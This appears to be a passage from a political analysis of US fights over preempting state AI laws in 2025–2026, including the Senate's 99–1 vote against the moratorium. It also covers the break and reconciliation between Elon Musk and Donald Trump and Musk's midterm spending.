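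Josh Hawley was among the first Republican senators to oppose the provision, and promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to remove it from the bill. Mike Davis went on the same show to attack what he called "AI amnesty" for monopolists, and asked viewers to call their senators. Greene said she would vote against the final bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to the congressional leaders against it. So did state attorneys general of both parties, though Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, put their number at 40 and Blackburn put it at 37.

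Most of these people were not populists in Bannon's sense. Governors have an interest in keeping their powers, and Sanders's letter praised Trump's plans for American dominance in AI. The Heritage Foundation, the largest conservative think tank, also opposed the provision, as did labor unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. The industry was not united either, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, publicly opposed a ten-year ban.

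### The night of June 30

The Senate spent the night of June 30 voting on amendments to the budget bill. Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening, about a day after announcing it, saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". According to Transformer, Bannon and others had been complaining angrily to her office. Child-safety groups and Cantwell's staff had been pointing to the burden clause. It is hard to know who changed her mind, but the critics of the burden clause had the better argument about the ELVIS Act, which she had set out to protect.

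Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted after four in the morning on July 1, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision. He opposed Trump's wider bill and had announced two days earlier that he would not run again.

Cruz voted with the other 98. He told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stood by it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). He blamed its failure on outside interests, including China and the governor of California, but did not mention the Republican governors. He then urged his colleagues to remove the provision. It was certain to lose by then, so a Republican who voted to keep it would have annoyed a governor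 and gained nothing.

The 99–1 vote is therefore a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Four days before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed ready to strike it. If all 47 voted to do so, only four Republicans would be needed. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled, Blackburn joined them, and Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska added their names to the amendment. If every senator had expected their vote to matter, the result might have been nearer 53–47. As Cruz said, the five-year deal could well have passed if Blackburn had kept to it, but the Senate never voted on it.

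Davis credited his own group and Bannon's show with the result. They deserve some of the credit, since Republican votes were the hardest to get and Republican callers were the most likely to win them. Davis also said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Trump did not fight publicly for the provision that night, and the White House endorsed the Senate's bill without it. But the populists supplied only a few of the votes. Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to broadband money also "backfired," as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) put it, because it gave rural states, many of them Republican, a reason to worry about their grants even if they had no interest in regulating AI.

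### Preemption after the vote

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the House committee that wrote the ban, immediately promised to keep trying, Inside Privacy reported. In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Many of those who had opposed the ban that summer objected again, and the leaders gave up in early December.

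On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so Trump's order targeted them indirectly. It set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. States on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money, which revived Cruz's tactic of using that money as pressure, this time without a vote in Congress. The order also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those protecting children. Trump had taken the tech right's side more openly than in July, but the exception for child-protection laws conceded one of Blackburn's main points.

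Trump's supporters remained divided over AI policy after the order. In January 2026 Bannon called the argument "by far the most brutal fight in Washington", in The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026). In May the populists moved from defending the states' right to regulate AI to seeking federal regulation. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked the president to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before release. Trump had been about to sign an order on AI that week but pulled out after technology billionaires lobbied him, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In early June he signed one that made federal reviews of new models voluntary.

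The next serious proposal in Congress was much narrower than the moratorium. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. It would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but would probably leave most of the ELVIS Act in force, since that law chiefly concerns what people do with AI.

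In return for preemption, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable dangers of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He objected that the federal rules would become a ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new dangers. Industry and labor groups also disliked the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

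By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader deal that would override state AI laws but also impose federal rules. Developers would have to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could appeal to a federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) took these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. The senators had published no text, so the details may well have changed since. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican leader; Cruz, who fourteen months earlier had wanted to stop the states from regulating AI without putting federal rules in place; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat whom the Congressional Record lists as a co-sponsor of the amendment that killed the moratorium.

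Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship. A preemption bill will then need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote and Trump to sign it. Another ban on state AI laws with nothing in return looks very unlikely. A bargain like September's is still possible, but the Democrats can now ask for more.

### Super PACs and data centers

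After the Senate vote, the industry put money into elections. In August 2025 Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The larger one, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025. Supporters of stricter rules built a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in early 2026.

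The industry gained little from its election spending. After the midterms, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It added that AI seemed to have decided few races apart from some local contests and ballot measures. Democrats won so widely that it is hard to tell what either side's advertising achieved.

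Voters had meanwhile begun to complain about something more tangible, the data centers that companies were building to run AI. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021, now chairs a group called Humans First. In June 2026 she was planning rallies against data centers in five states, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). Opponents usually object that data centers use too much electricity and water and that the AI inside them will take people's jobs, concerns that resonate even with people who have never thought about preemption.

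Bannon went further and backed a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both progressives in Congress, to ban new data centers nationwide. The ban would override any state that wanted them, so states' rights cannot have been his main reason for opposing the moratorium. Trump wrote that a community would refuse data centers only if it wanted to be "backwards and poor". Some Republicans who had to win elections were less sure. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, moved to pause or restrict some projects after years of promoting the industry, and advertisements criticizing data centers appeared in more than 70 congressional races, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. But the proposed ban had little support in Congress. In September 2026 Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and all 14 supporters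 of the House version were Democrats.

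## The break between Musk and Trump, and the return

While the Senate was rewriting the moratorium in June 2025, Elon Musk was trying to defeat the entire bill that contained it, the One Big Beautiful Bill. His public quarrel with Trump over the bill continued on and off until September. A year later he was giving Republicans more money than any other donor.

### Strains before June 2025

Musk's position in Washington had been weakening for months. At a cabinet meeting in early March he argued with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, over DOGE's cuts to their departments. Trump then made clear that the secretaries, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. On April 1 a conservative judge lost an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, although Musk had spent more than $20 million on the race. Trump had been mentioning Musk in posts about six times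 a week but had stopped by April.

They also disagreed about tariffs. Musk said he hoped for free trade between the United States and Europe, and called Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro a moron. Meanwhile protesters were gathering outside Tesla showrooms, and the company's first-quarter profit fell by 71 percent. Musk told investors on April 22 that he would spend less time on DOGE. He would have had to leave soon anyway, because he was a "special government employee", a status that normally limits service to 130 days a year.

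The last of these strains concerned NASA, one of SpaceX's largest customers. Trump had nominated Musk's ally Jared Isaacman, a payments entrepreneur who had flown to orbit with SpaceX, to lead the agency. On May 30 Trump gave Musk a friendly farewell in the Oval Office. The New York Times later reported that after the journalists left, Trump confronted Musk about Isaacman's past donations to Democrats. Within hours he told Isaacman that he was withdrawing the nomination.

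### From "disgusting abomination" to the America Party

Musk had first criticized the bill in a CBS interview on May 27, saying that it increased the deficit and undermined DOGE's work. On June 3 he called it a "disgusting abomination" and threatened that the politicians who supported it would lose in November 2026.

Trump answered on June 5, during a televised meeting with the German chancellor. He said he was very disappointed in Musk and that Musk "only developed a problem" with the bill because it cut tax credits for electric vehicles. Musk replied on X while Trump was still talking, according to Price's *How Trump and Musk's relationship flamed out* (2025). Musk wrote that without him Trump would have lost the election and Democrats would control the House, adding "Such ingratitude", according to Axios' *Musk goes nuclear* (2025).

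Trump then suggested saving billions by ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk claimed, without offering evidence, that the administration was withholding its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein because Trump was in them. He also shared a call for Trump's impeachment and announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that NASA uses to send astronauts to the International Space Station. The Washington Examiner reported that he dropped that threat hours later, after an X user advised him to "cool off". Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day, which took about $152 billion off the company's value.

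Within days Musk deleted the posts about Epstein and impeachment. He phoned Trump on June 9, and on June 11 he wrote that he regretted some of his posts because "they went too far". The truce ended in late June, when the Senate produced a new draft of the bill and Musk said it would be political suicide for the Republicans. On July 1 a reporter asked Trump whether he would deport Musk, who was born in South Africa but has been an American citizen since 2002. "We'll have to take a look," Trump said. He called DOGE "the monster that might have to go back and eat Elon", according to Fortune (2025).

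Trump signed the bill on July 4, and Musk announced a new political party, the America Party, the next day. He had suggested targeting two or three Senate seats and eight to ten House districts, which could be enough to decide close votes in a divided Congress. But a new party has to qualify for the ballot separately in each state, and people close to Musk told The New York Times that he had not understood how hard this would be. By the end of August he had halted the plan. Campaign filings later showed that on June 27, a day before he resumed his attacks on the bill, he had given $15 million to Republican super PACs, including $5 million to Trump's own.

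### What caused the break

Musk said he broke with Trump over the public debt. On June 4 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. That was more than ten times the roughly $180 billion DOGE then claimed to have saved, a figure that outside reviewers thought inflated. Musk had already complained about the debt on May 27, before he had any known grievance over Isaacman. The timing is good evidence that he meant it, but weaker evidence that he cared enough about the debt to end an alliance over it. The final law was estimated by the same office to add even more, $3.4 trillion, and he returned to Trump without any concession on the debt.

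Trump said Musk opposed the bill because it ended early the tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars. Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk says ‘without me, Trump would have lost the election’*, also linked Musk's opposition to the harm the bill would do to Tesla. JPMorgan analysts thought losing the credit could cost the company about $1.2 billion a year. Musk called Trump's charge false and said the cuts to the credits could stay if Congress removed the "pork". He had said in 2024 that ending the subsidies would hurt Tesla's competitors more than Tesla. Still, his complaints in late June were partly about energy. He objected that the Senate draft favored old industries over new ones. The draft threatened solar power, and Tesla was selling solar panels and batteries. His business interests probably added to his anger, but he was offering to give up the subsidy that Trump accused him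 of defending.

The timing of Jared Isaacman's withdrawn nomination fits the change in Musk's tone. Musk was politely disappointed in the bill on May 27. The White House withdrew his ally's nomination to lead NASA the following weekend, and by June 3 Musk was calling the bill an abomination. Trump named Isaacman as a point of contention on June 5. Isaacman said he believed he lost the nomination more because of Musk's departure than because of his own donations. Musk later called Sergio Gor, the White House personnel director whom several reports blamed for the withdrawal, a "snake".

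These grievances don't explain why Musk brought up Epstein. By the afternoon of June 5, he and Trump were arguing about who deserved credit for winning the 2024 election and which of them owed the other. Both were used to insulting opponents online, each owned a social network, and they had traded insults in 2022. The federal debt probably started the dispute and the withdrawal of Isaacman's nomination made it bitter, but personal rivalry turned a disagreement over a budget into threats against spacecraft and contracts.

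### Musk without the tech right

Steve Bannon tried to make the break a victory for the populists. The Independent reported that he urged Trump to "seize SpaceX tonight, before midnight" under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. He also wanted the government to investigate Musk's immigration status, reported drug use and attempts to get classified briefings on China, according to Mediaite's *Bannon Says He’s Advising Trump to DEPORT Elon Musk Immediately*. Bannon told NPR's Inskeep and Manuel that Musk had "crossed the Rubicon" by backing impeachment, in *No ‘going back’ for Elon Musk after calling for Trump impeachment* (2025).

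Bannon had been trying to get rid of Musk since the visa fight, and he exploited a quarrel between Musk and Trump that he had not started. Trump's remark about deportation on July 1 came close to Bannon's demand. But Trump's aides indicated within days of the break that he would not cancel the contracts, and he never seized the company or opened a deportation case.

The main subject of the quarrel, the debt, did not divide the two factions either. Senators Rand Paul and Ron Johnson and Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky had made the same complaint about it as Musk, but they belong to an older group of Republicans who want a smaller government, not to the tech right. Massie had voted against the bill in May, and Musk promised on July 1 to donate to his reelection campaign. Bannon, who had warned about cuts to Medicaid, had more reason than these men to fear how further cuts would affect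 Trump's voters. Musk did oppose the populists on tariffs, but he also opposed Trump on them.

Musk does not seem to have been fighting for the tech right, most of whose leading figures stayed with Trump. Some of Musk's allies feared that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan would lose their White House jobs, but both kept them. On July 23, less than seven weeks after the break, the administration published an AI plan that Sacks had helped to write and that gave the industry much of what it wanted.

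The bill Musk was trying to defeat also contained the tech right's most important demand on AI, a moratorium on state AI laws. If he had succeeded in early June, the moratorium would have failed too. His widely reported attacks were about debt, spending and energy, and he does not appear to have mentioned the moratorium in them.

It is hard to guess which side Musk would have taken, because his record on AI rules differs from that of his allies. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, although he found it a "tough call". For models costing more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut the models down. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and the governor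 vetoed it. In September 2026 Musk backed a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow AI development.

However, Musk does not support every AI law. He incorporated his AI company, xAI, in the same month as the 2023 letter, and in December 2025 xAI sued California over its law on disclosing training data. He seems to favor rules meant to prevent catastrophes more than rules about how companies do business, but the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing either.

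### The reconciliation

By August 2025, Trump was speaking more kindly of Musk, calling him a good person who had "had a bad moment". Senior advisers and mutual friends had been working to bring the two together. One of them was the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, according to Al Bawaba's *The $100 Million peace offering that reunited Trump and Musk* (2026), which retold Wall Street Journal reporting. A gunman killed Kirk that September, and Trump and Musk shook hands and talked at the memorial service on September 21. Regular contact followed.

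Musk soon got back some of what he had lost. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November, and this time the Senate confirmed him. Gor left the White House to become ambassador to India. In May 2026 Musk joined Trump's delegation to Beijing, and on October 8 Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science and called him a "national treasure". Neal noted in *Musk’s Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed* (2026) that Trump honored several other technology executives at the same event, including Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The medal was therefore less of a personal favor than it may sound.

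The friendship did not fully recover. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that neither man expected it to, and that Trump was privately saying the feud had changed the relationship permanently.

### Half a billion dollars for the Republicans

In May 2025, Musk said of his political spending, "I'm going to do a lot less in the future." By October 12, 2026, he had spent roughly $366 million on the midterm cycle, compared with about $290 million on the entire 2024 election. About $90 million of the $366 million paid for work left over from 2024 or for other causes, such as the Wisconsin judge, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk has spent $276 million on midterms to help Republicans* (2026). He had given the other $276 million since July.

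The count of Musk's contributions kept rising as filings appeared. By October 31 it was at least $445.77 million, according to The New Indian Express' *Elon Musk contributes at least $445.77 mn to Republican-aligned groups* (2026). Two days later, The New York Times counted $474 million by adding state records and tax filings to the federal ones, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *‘I’ve done enough’*.

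The final totals for Musk's donations differ. EFE's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026) gives $515 million, while Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of $486 million. Both add about $41 million for the last weeks of the campaign. The higher total probably starts from the $474 million and the lower one from the federal filings alone, which would account for the whole difference. Neither includes gifts to groups that keep their donors secret. Musk's super PAC, America PAC, returned $20.3 million to him after the election.

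The money bought little. More than $200 million went to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost to James Talarico. Mesa wrote in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (2026) that Talarico was the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. The BBC found that 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost, according to Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026). Some of the other 62 would have won without his support.

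### Why he came back

The usual explanation for Musk's return is business. SpaceX earns a great deal from government contracts, and regulators can do serious damage to Tesla. NBC News found in May 2025 that the Justice Department had dropped a case against SpaceX, that the Labor Department had canceled a civil rights review of Tesla, and that more than 40 other federal matters involving Musk's companies had become inactive. *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026) cautions that staff cuts could explain some of the inaction. All of this happened before the break, so it cannot have been a reward for returning, but it shows what Musk stood to lose by remaining Trump's enemy.

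Musk's business interests explain his reconciliation with Trump better than they explain his donations. SpaceX's government contracts had survived the quarrel, partly because the company and the government depended on each other equally, and Musk could have stayed on good terms with Trump for much less than half a billion dollars.

Fear of Democratic investigations fits the timing better. House Democrats wanted to examine Musk's contracts and his work at DOGE, and most of his giving came after July 2026, as their chances of winning Congress improved. Democrats would control the committees unless Republicans won a majority. But Musk gave $168 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans and just $30 million to its counterpart in the House, where the demands for investigations came from. He may have expected Republicans to lose the House anyway.

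His own account fits that pattern more closely. Four days before the election he wrote that the country needed 51 Republican senators in 2029, according to Commander's *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (2026). Otherwise, he argued, a Democratic sweep in 2028 would let the party add states, legalize illegal immigrants and enlarge the Supreme Court, and so hold power permanently. The prediction is extreme, but it gives a reason to focus on the Senate, because senators elected in 2026 will still be in office in 2029. The gifts of June 2025 also suggest that Musk never stopped preferring Republicans to Democrats, even while he threatened to replace both. Shared politics therefore probably explains most of his giving, although the investigations gave him a personal reason to spend the money in 2026.

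After the defeat Musk moved away from Trump's movement again, this time without attacking Trump. At a New York Times conference on November 18 he said "I'm not MAGA", described himself as moderate and admitted to feeling "pretty foolish" about the spending. Other technology executives were also distancing themselves from the president. Barrow reported in *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (2026) that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, insisted he was a lifelong Democrat.

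Trump replied that Musk was a friend with "very good intentions". Musk had accompanied him on a second trip to China that week, according to Scribner's *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup* (2026). Before the election Trump had said he would protect Musk if Democrats investigated him, but a president cannot stop Congress from issuing subpoenas. Ruben Gallego and Yassamin Ansari, two Arizona Democrats in Congress, suggested that Musk could face investigation whether or not he broke with MAGA.
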